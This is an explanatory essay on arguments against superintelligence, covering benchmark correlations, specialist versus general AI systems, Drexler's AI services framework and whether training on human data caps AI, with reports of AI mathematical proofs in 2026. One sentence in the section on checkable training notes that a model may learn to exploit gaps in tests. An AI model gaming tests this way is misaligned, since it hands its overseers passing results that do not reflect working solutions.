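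Krakauer also reports a later drop to 64% on four benchmarks, after companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. He calls this figure descriptive because it comes from only four models, too few to test whether it differs from chance.

For the other groups, he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and kept a component only if it was larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data. The first component passed in all seven analyses, and the second passed in none. At most, then, the general factor weakened from extremely strong to a level still above the usual human figure of 40 to 60%.

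Krakauer's evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But removing the component would produce an average like this in almost any data. When five tests count about equally towards the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above average on one test has to be below average on others, and the expected average correlation is about −0.25.

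Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). These correlations may reflect two narrower abilities below the general one, as psychologists find in people.

### Signs of a second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar analysis of a wider collection of benchmarks. It found one large component and a second whose size was borderline compared with what random data would produce. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own with software tools, but poor at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The writer named this component "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

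Vision also differs from other abilities in NeuroCognition, which adapts three psychological tests used on people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave it to ten models. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But their scores on one part, in which the model looks at a grid of shapes and picks the missing one, correlated at only 0.09 with those averages. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from ten models or fewer, but the gap between them is large.

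The number of dimensions researchers find depends on which tests they include. Suppose models had two unrelated abilities, and a researcher chose nine tests that measured only the first and one that measured only the second. The first component would account for 90% of the variation in scores. Most of the tests in these studies involve reading text and writing an answer, so the studies provide little evidence about abilities such as controlling a robot or completing a project that takes months.

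The results also depend on which models are included. Kearns's 4,395 models come from a leaderboard that covered only 64 basic designs. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 because so many were redundant. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and Krakauer adds that companies train with the popular benchmarks in mind.

### Why the factor does not put AI on a human scale

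If one dimension dominates, it makes sense to summarize a model's ability with a single number, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at each index value.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the benchmarks. Epoch says it expected strong correlations because it builds the index from those benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index summarizes some benchmarks much better than others. The set of benchmarks also changes, and in July 2026 Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more, seven of which feed into the index.

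The index is useful for ranking models, but neither it nor any of the factors measures how close a model is to human ability. Correlations don't depend on average scores. If every model got 30 points more on one test, the correlations would not change, though the models might have gone from scoring far below people to far above them.

Krakauer's scale measures models only relative to one another. He gave 0 to the weakest of his 19 models and 100 to the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, with GPT-4 at 58. The scale includes no people, and 100 is not an upper limit on ability. If he added a stronger model, that model would be scored 100 and GPT-4's score would fall, even though its ability had not changed.

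To put people on such a scale, researchers would have to give them the same tests as the models. Even then, one number might not describe both people and models. A model could get the same total as a person while knowing far more and reading diagrams far worse.

### Different causes in people and machines

Several critics argue that the general factor in AI is not the same thing as human g. People in a psychologist's sample are separate members of a natural population, whereas AI models, as Krakauer notes, are successive attempts to improve on earlier ones. Most models also share a basic design and much of their training text. Any of these facts could make models' scores rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to human brains.

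People and models also make different errors. In one NeuroCognition test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. The 11 people who took it struggled mainly to remember their earlier moves, and scored almost perfectly once they could see a list of those moves. Several models had the full list and still scored near zero on a hard version with images.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, states as a theorem that the two factors have no causes in common, but doesn't prove it. Reddy's data are also hard to rely on, because the abstract reports accuracy near zero on knowledge questions and, in the next sentence, a perfect score for every model on the same kind of question.

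Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that psychologists who say a test measures science literacy have to show that differences in science literacy cause the differences in scores, and rule out other explanations. Nobody has yet done this for the general factor in AI models. Until someone does, a model's score on that factor is no evidence that the model has the capacity behind human g, if there is one, and no reason to give it an IQ.

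But we can measure how broad a system's abilities are without knowing what produces them. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should do this and drop the assumption of a hidden trait called intelligence. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do the accounts, write the letters and fix the website doesn't need to know whether these abilities come from one underlying capacity or many.

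### What this does to the objection

People's mental abilities have something general in common, and so do those of today's language models on the tests researchers have given them. Kelly could still be right that intelligence is a space with many dimensions, because points in such a space can lie close to a single line, as the models in these studies mostly do.

When abilities are positively correlated, it is easier to say that one model is smarter than another, because one is much more often ahead on every ability. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.8, one of two minds will be ahead on all of twenty abilities more than a third of the time. If the abilities were independent, this would happen about once in 500,000 comparisons.

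The milder claim that no single number captures everything about a mind still holds. Psychologists accept it for people, and some otherwise strong AI models are poor at interpreting images, which supports it for AI.

The results also barely affect Kelly's comparison between different kinds of mind. People who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at reading, but a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can't read. Similarly, the correlation between skills among language models doesn't guarantee that a model better than us at mathematics will be better than us at running a company.

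Factor analysis of human scores also can't show whether general ability can keep rising, or whether g would still mean something beyond the human range, because it describes only the people in the sample. Among AI models, bigger training runs have so far raised many abilities together, which is some reason to expect the next ones to do the same. But the correlations between abilities neither set a limit on general ability nor guarantee that it will keep rising.

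## Whether specialized systems must beat general ones

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but a system can be good at many tasks and still be worse at each than a system built only for that task. Some critics think this always happens, because any gain at one task reduces the ability or resources a system has for others. They conclude that no general system could become superintelligent.

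### Hoel's argument from evolution

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, published an evolutionary version of this argument in 2017 and has since updated it on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that the no-free-lunch theorems cover every possible problem, regardless of how likely each one is, so he relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle". Under this principle, which he takes to hold across evolution, learning and engineering, adapting a system to one job handicaps it at others.

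Hoel's main illustration is a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whichever species does best there. It would have to stand more heat than deep-sea vent bacteria, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its hardiness) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but Hoel says nothing could build it, because a mutation that helps in one niche often, and perhaps always, hurts in others. He thinks the same is true of minds, so no single brain or network could play perfect Go, find two matching pixels in television static, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. In his view, specialists would outcompete a generalist that did fairly well at all of these.

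The superorganism has to beat the best competitor in every niche, but a superintelligence only has to beat people. Suppose two abilities trade off point for point, so that any machine's scores on them add up to at most 1,000, and people score 100 on each. A specialist scores 1,000 on one ability and nothing on the other. A balanced machine scores 500 on each, so it loses to the specialist in each ability but scores five times as high as people on both. Hoel's principle therefore holds in this example without preventing a machine from exceeding people at both abilities.

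A reader of the essay similarly replied that there may be a boundary where improving one ability always means losing some of another, but humans could be far inside it. The reader added that evolution shaped our trade-offs for survival and reproduction, and that an AI could give up skill at throwing stones at mammoths for skill at predicting the stock market. Software can also change its trade-offs from one hour to the next, which no animal can do with its body.

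Hoel needs evidence that humans are already near the boundary, but his evidence is about simple AI programs. He cites Julian Togelius's research on AIs that play computer games, in which no program did well across a whole range of games. Hoel has since conceded that individual agents can now do very well at multiple tasks. He expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

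### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy has less to spend on each task as it takes on more of them, so they expect a system that concentrates on a few tasks to do better at those. They add that learning several tasks at once can cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for space inside the network and learning one can worsen performance on another. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task.

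Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a proposed goal for AI developers, would not have them settle for narrow tools. It is first described as a system that could learn to outdo people at every important human task, but the formal definition drops the word "important". SAI would be measured by how quickly a system picks up new skills, because nobody could ever finish testing it on every skill separately.

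A machine that met this definition would have a great deal of general intelligence in the ordinary sense and could surpass us at any job we do. Goldfeder and colleagues say only that it would reach that point by specializing as it went. If its developers could copy it, they could have one copy learn medicine and another learn law.

Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, who is far weaker at chess than the best programs, to show that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks we evolved for. But Carlsen and the program both concentrate on chess, and the program wins because it can examine far more positions. So a specialist can lose to any rival with enough extra resources, including a generalist.

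### What ten tasks cost

Whether the energy argument works depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose learning each of ten tasks separately takes 20 units of computing, or 200 in all. Suppose also that the tasks share a core, such as understanding language and knowing basic facts about the world, which takes 60 units to learn, and that each task then takes 4 more. A single generalist can learn all ten using 60 + 10 × 4 = 100 units, half as much.

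| Number of tasks | Separate specialists | One generalist with a shared core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 64 |
| 3 | 60 | 72 |
| 4 | 80 | 76 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 460 |

The specialists are cheaper up to three tasks, and the generalist is cheaper from the fourth onwards. In general, if the core costs C, and a task costs s by itself or a on top of the core, the generalist is cheaper when the number of tasks is greater than

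C / (s − a)

which here is 60/16, or 3.75.

If the tasks share nothing, the generalist has no core to reuse and needs 200 units for all ten, the same as the specialists. If the tasks also interfere with each other, so that each needs 2 more units, the generalist needs 220 and the specialists win. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, so the dispute is about how much real tasks share. Language models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, which suggests that tasks done by reading and writing share a lot. Folding laundry probably shares less with them, because it depends on controlling hands.

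The energy argument is right when the specialist and the generalist have equal budgets. A specialist with 100 units could use 60 on the core and 40 on its one task, where the generalist used 4, so it should do better at that task. But ten such specialists would need 1,000 units, and in practice budgets are seldom equal. People in every field may buy access to a general model, so its developer can afford to spend far more on it than one field would pay for.

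Someone who already has the core can also add an eleventh task for 4 units instead of 20. Developers make many specialized models this way, by training a general model further on material from one field. The line between specialist and generalist is therefore less sharp than the argument implies.

### Medical models against general ones

Medicine is a good test of the argument because many developers have built medical language models and researchers have compared them with general ones.

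*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 clinical cases from online platforms, each with advice from a physician. For every case, a program turned the physician's advice into a list of scored criteria, with negative points for harmful advice. Suppose a case has three criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a penalty of 8 for recommending antibiotics for a virus. An answer that meets the first two criteria but also recommends antibiotics scores (10 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 40%.

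In *LiveMedBench*, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, ahead of a leading general model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 18.3%. So not every general model beat the specialists, although the paper says that general models "consistently outperform" them. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the answers, and its scores correlated at only 0.54 with those of physicians, so part of OpenAI's lead may come from the grader.

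The models' errors may explain why specialist training didn't help more. Among the worst answers from the leading models, made-up facts and gaps in medical knowledge each accounted for at most 8%. Between 35 and 48% came from neglecting or failing to combine details of the patient's situation, and another 22 to 32% from applying general guidelines too broadly. Reading more medical textbooks probably wouldn't fix these last two kinds of error.

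*PsychiatryBench* (2025) found a similar split. MedGemma, a medical model that Google built from its general model Gemma 3, averaged 78.5% across psychiatric tasks, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was strong at classification and recall but scored 81.7% at writing management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, where the best general models scored about 96%.

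None of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialization, because the general models are usually also larger and newer. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but cautioned against reading this as evidence that medical training fails. A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it came from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made this comparison using questions about how to appraise biomedical articles. Most pairs did not differ significantly, and in several the general model scored higher.

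Specialized systems do better when cost matters. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma beat substantially larger general models at medical tasks involving images, and its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma also did only slightly worse than general models of the same size on tests of general ability. This counts against the strong form of Hoel's principle, since a large gain in one niche came with only a small loss elsewhere.

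In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, an even smaller specialist, with about 100 million parameters, was trained on a hospital's own records to sort patients' requests. It beat both a general and a medical model with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers say the comparison was lopsided because the larger models had seen none of the hospital's data. Still, the result shows that a little training on the exact task can help more than a much larger model size. The specialists' advantage may not last, since developers can give large models the same training. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared models that handle both images and text, and found that light adaptation often changed how they compared in practice. It concluded that building on very large general models may be more promising than relying on smaller medical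 ones.

The most disputed comparison involves medical tools that doctors already use. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two of these tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard tests. Peer reviewers objected that these models might have seen the answers during training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians, three to each answer, judged the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models again did better.

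UpToDate called the sample too small and impossible to reproduce. OpenEvidence alleged "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had earlier asked it for access to its system. The researchers stand by the study. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence was better than the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Neither result settles the matter, because there is an interested party on each side. According to Spichak, several experts also noted that the physicians' preferences may be a poor guide to patients' health.

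Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the study, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. This fits the benchmark results better than the claim that either kind of system is better overall. Specialized systems are useful for narrow, well-defined jobs, and general models do better when a case requires combining many kinds of information.

### Mathematics, chess and proteins

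Competition mathematics has moved from specialized systems to general ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, two Google DeepMind systems specialized in formal proof and geometry, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model read the problems in ordinary English and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general reasoning model.

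Google DeepMind had given Gemini some specialized help: extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and hints on approaching Olympiad questions. As in the cost example, it had built the general core and then added a little for this task. Olympiad problems are also short and have definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about research that takes years.

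Chess engines and protein structure prediction are the best cases for the view that specialized systems must beat general ones. A chess engine does almost nothing except search and evaluate positions, which it can do millions of times a second. A language model that reasons in sentences wastes most of its computation when it plays chess. Goldfeder and colleagues call AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, the archetype of a successful specialist, because its designers chose both its architecture and its training for that one task.

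They accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge, and they don't claim that specialized systems need hand-coded expertise. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins as computing grows, but they think a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

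A general system could be better than people at every task even if a specialized system beat it at each one. The best possible protein predictor will probably be a specialist, but people were never good at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and chess engines play far better than any human. A general system could therefore come second to AlphaFold at proteins and to a chess engine at chess and still outperform people at both.

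### Generalists that use specialist programs

A general system doesn't have to match specialized systems if it can use them. A language model that can run a chess engine only has to recognise that it faces a chess problem, pass the position to the engine and play the move that comes back, and it will play as well as the engine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler expected neural networks to use conventional software for physics, image rendering and symbolic mathematics, through interfaces that would at worst be like the ones people use.

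Critics can answer that people can run chess engines too, so a strong specialist program doesn't by itself put a general AI ahead of a person who has the same program. The advantage goes to whoever uses such programs better, which takes general skills such as choosing the right one, noticing when its output is wrong, and connecting one program's results to the next. A machine could also be much faster at these, since it doesn't have to read a screen and type.

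Specialization can also happen inside one system. Drexler describes a translation network in which a managing component sends fragments of a sentence to several small "expert" networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts started out alike, and each specialized during training in some peculiar aspect of text. Goldfeder and colleagues cite networks like these as evidence for their view. They say that a system that folds both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization".

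Critics of superintelligence lose most of what they need from the specialization argument if a general system may contain specialized parts and call on outside ones. The claim that specialized systems outperform general ones is then compatible with a single system that beats humans at everything, and it becomes a claim about how engineers should organize such a system.

### Drexler's collection of services

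Drexler takes specialization further and reaches a very different conclusion from Hoel's. He proposes that a collection of specialized AI services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), could together be superhuman at almost any task without any single agent having all the abilities. In his 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI.

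His argument starts from the observation that AI systems perform tasks for people. Developing a new AI system is also a set of tasks, such as working out what the user wants, suggesting designs, testing them and fixing faults. As AI improves, it can do more of these tasks, and eventually the collection of AI services includes one that develops new services. That service can supply any ability the collection lacks when somebody needs it, so the collection as a whole is general even if every part of it is narrow. AI progress could also speed itself up in this way, without any one system rewriting its own code.

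Drexler compares a system of specialized AI services to a large company. No individual can do everything a chemical manufacturer does. Some employees learn organic chemistry while others learn finance or customer relations, and they can learn at the same time because the subjects have little to do with one another. He pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with larger tiles for broader services and gaps where abilities are missing. The system would represent jobs and services as lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and pick the service nearest to each job.

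The company comparison works best when a job can be split into separate parts. The errors in *LiveMedBench* suggest that some jobs can't. A patient may have a heart condition, a kidney condition and a drug allergy, and the hard part is finding a treatment that suits all three. A cardiology service and a kidney service could each give advice that is good on its own but dangerous when combined. Drexler would add a service to coordinate them, but that service would need to understand much of both fields, and the more it understood, the more it would resemble a general system.

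Drexler's report appeared shortly before large language models took off, and these models have made general systems easier to build than the report assumed. One model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and companies adapt it to particular jobs with instructions or a little extra training. Ngo had discussed Drexler's idea with him several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on his blog Thinking Complete, he wrote that the idea was important but that he was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

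Even so, CAIS shows why the specialization argument offers people little protection. If specialists always beat generalists, an accountant would face an accounting system, a radiologist a system that reads scans, and a military commander one that plans campaigns. Drexler thinks such a world would be easier to control than one with a single superintelligent agent, partly because each service would have a bounded task, but he doesn't think it would be safe. He warns that the services could make it easier to build dangerous agents and could give bad actors abilities they now lack.

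## Whether learning from human data caps AI at human level

The language models in these comparisons, both general and medical, learned mostly from text that people wrote. Some critics conclude that such models can never become better than people, because a system that learns by imitation can at best equal what it imitates. Others make the independent claim that developers are about to run out of useful human data.

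### Predicting text and copying a writer

In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. Copying one writer would require only that writer's abilities, but the next document might be by a physicist, a con artist or a six-year-old. The model has to infer from a few lines who is writing, then predict what that person will write.

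Some text is also much harder to predict than it was to write. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder when the primes are large. Similarly, a chemist who wrote in a paper that a solution turned blue only had to look at it, but a model needs some chemistry to predict "blue" after "turned".

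So the training task is still hard for a model at the human level, but the model may not learn the hard parts. No one expects a model to learn to factor huge numbers from lists of primes, for example. Training on prediction also rewards a model for predicting mistakes. If a model can tell that a weak chess player is about to blunder, and we ask it to continue the game, it will blunder too, so getting better play out of it takes something more than prediction.

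Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies differently, arguing that the objection confuses levels of description. A human brain predicts its next sensory input in the same sense that a language model predicts the next token, and nobody thinks this limits what people can work out.

### Combining imperfect judges

One way to get more than imitation out of human data is to combine many people's answers. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

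0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The panel is right 78.4% of the time, though no member does better than 70%. The gain shrinks when the judges make the same mistakes. This would happen, for example, if all the judges believed the same falsehood on 20% of the questions and each was independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest, which would still give each judge a score of 70% overall.

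| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared error on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

When judges share an error, adding more of them soon stops helping. Voting makes things worse if each judge is usually wrong. When three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, for example, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time.

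Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for this effect in chess. They trained several networks, each with 50 million parameters, on games from a database of about a billion played on the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each game was a line of text giving only the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

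The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its first choice. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly between three different blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. Near zero, it always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. If the other 60% had all made the same blunder, the model would make that blunder every time.

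Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that reproduces its experts' choices in exactly the same proportions can never beat the best of them, because its score is the average of theirs. They also trained chess networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, which makes a network almost always play its most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500, although another calculation in the paper puts the weaker one nearer 1450. The 1500 network did not exceed its players. The researchers suspect this is because better players make less varied mistakes, and they found less variety in the moves from the higher-rated games.

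A rating of 1500 is still that of an ordinary amateur, and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing noise is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Their experiment shows that an imitator can outplay the people it imitates, but the margin was only a few hundred rating points.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was first trained on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play in 2017, given only the rules.

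At each turn, AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to search through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. After a longer run of 40 days, DeepMind rated it 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that earlier version.

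In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that human players inherit a vast store of Go knowledge, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed them without using any of that knowledge, and he asked why our general problem-solving should be different. He added that civilization also taught itself, since we didn't learn from aliens. But self-teaching is easier in Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Civilization took thousands of years, partly because it is seldom so clear which ideas work.

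### When public text runs out

The best-known forecast for the second claim is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). A later update estimates that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024 (range 130 to 2,100 trillion), and that developers could use 10 to 40% of this without much loss of quality. It counts training on the same text several times as worth up to five times as much text, which brings the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens.

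The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate the stock would last a little over four years:

10 trillion × 2.4^4.2 ≈ 400 trillion

The full model in "Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) gave 2028 as the median year in which a training run would need all public human-written text, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

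At the end of 2026, the forecast's range has begun but its median is still two years away, so the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't easily tell how close they are. Meanwhile, AI has continued to improve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant only for top experts.

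Villalobos and colleagues suggested that AI progress could continue after the supply of text runs out if developers generated artificial data, learned more from each document, or drew on richer sources such as video. They estimated that the video on the web is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens. They also cited a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there was a 10% chance of AI progress stalling for lack of data.

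### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can also train a model on its own attempts at problems. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the developers adjust the model so that the reasoning behind the correct answers becomes more likely. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, 10,000 tries yield about ten correct solutions that no person had to write. If it succeeds once in a billion, it will almost certainly learn nothing from those 10,000 tries, so developers need hard problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

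This method suits code and mathematics because a computer can run a program to test what it does, and can check each line of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Justin Asher compared training on large numbers of such problems to how AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned Go.

A program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out, and a model may learn to exploit such gaps. The proof checker Lean is much stricter because it accepts or rejects a proof as a whole. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

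### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The best model solved about 5% of them at the set's launch in July 2025. Epoch later corrected errors across its FrontierMath problems and published a new version with 43 in Tier 4. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The gain is large, but the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so the result shows a model matching experts across many fields at once, not yet surpassing all of them.

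Open problems test that directly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them as the most interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

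Epoch AI also tried Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and various set-ups. It solved five over all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. It disproved one in all six attempts but solved another in only one of three. Requiring Lean makes the test harder because the model has to formalize any earlier results it relies on. For a different Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had settled, the written proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

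An open problem may also have a solution that nobody has noticed. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature. Epoch's problems are less likely to have an overlooked solution, since Bloom knows them well and no solution to any of them was known in August 2026. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, and many of those solutions came in a single release by OpenAI.

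That release, which OpenAI published on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. An unreleased model had solved these problems, fully or in part, out of about 4,000 it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

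OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error in one had undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It then revised 14 more, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. To check the results without a Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the papers, which are hard to read. One claimed result, which does have a Lean proof, is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far.

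### Results since October

OpenAI made a larger claim on 26 October, when it announced that its model had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. The full problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof accepted it on 10 November. They compared its Lean version with the problem, but said they did not fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

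On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that a day later the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. This is the best-verified of the famous results, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no human fully understood the proof, and that the institute behind the prize had not decided whether to award it.

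Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He found a substitute for a step that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Claude worked out the crucial details. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Lean code can also verify a different proof from the one in the paper it accompanies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem by a different argument.

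The claim that imitation caps AI at human level is hard to defend now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, because the training data contained no proof to copy. A critic can still make the weaker claim that machines only finish what people have started. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, since it rests on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The Yang–Mills proof likewise extends Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the other half of the Yang–Mills problem has no such groundwork, and guessed that a solution is far off.

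Human mathematicians also build on their predecessors, so this dependence isn't unique to machines. Early signs suggest it may be weakening. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several results from late November share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. Three independent programs have checked one of these proofs, but there is no public record of a full review by mathematicians. If AI solved the second half of Yang–Mills, it would be much harder to argue that it needs people to lay the groundwork.

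### Where answers are slow, costly or disputed

Training against a checker works when answers are quick and easy to check and nobody disputes the verdict. Some of mathematics doesn't meet these conditions. Lean cannot measure whether a proof is clear or insightful, and the October papers were weakest in these respects. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports a remark by a senior colleague of its writer that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the papers straight in the bin. Training may improve most what a program can score, or OpenAI may simply have put little effort into making the papers readable.

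The problem is worse outside mathematics and code because feedback can be slower and harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero got the results of millions of games in three days, but a government that changes how schools teach reading may wait 15 years to see the effect on earnings, and economists will still argue over how much the new teaching contributed.

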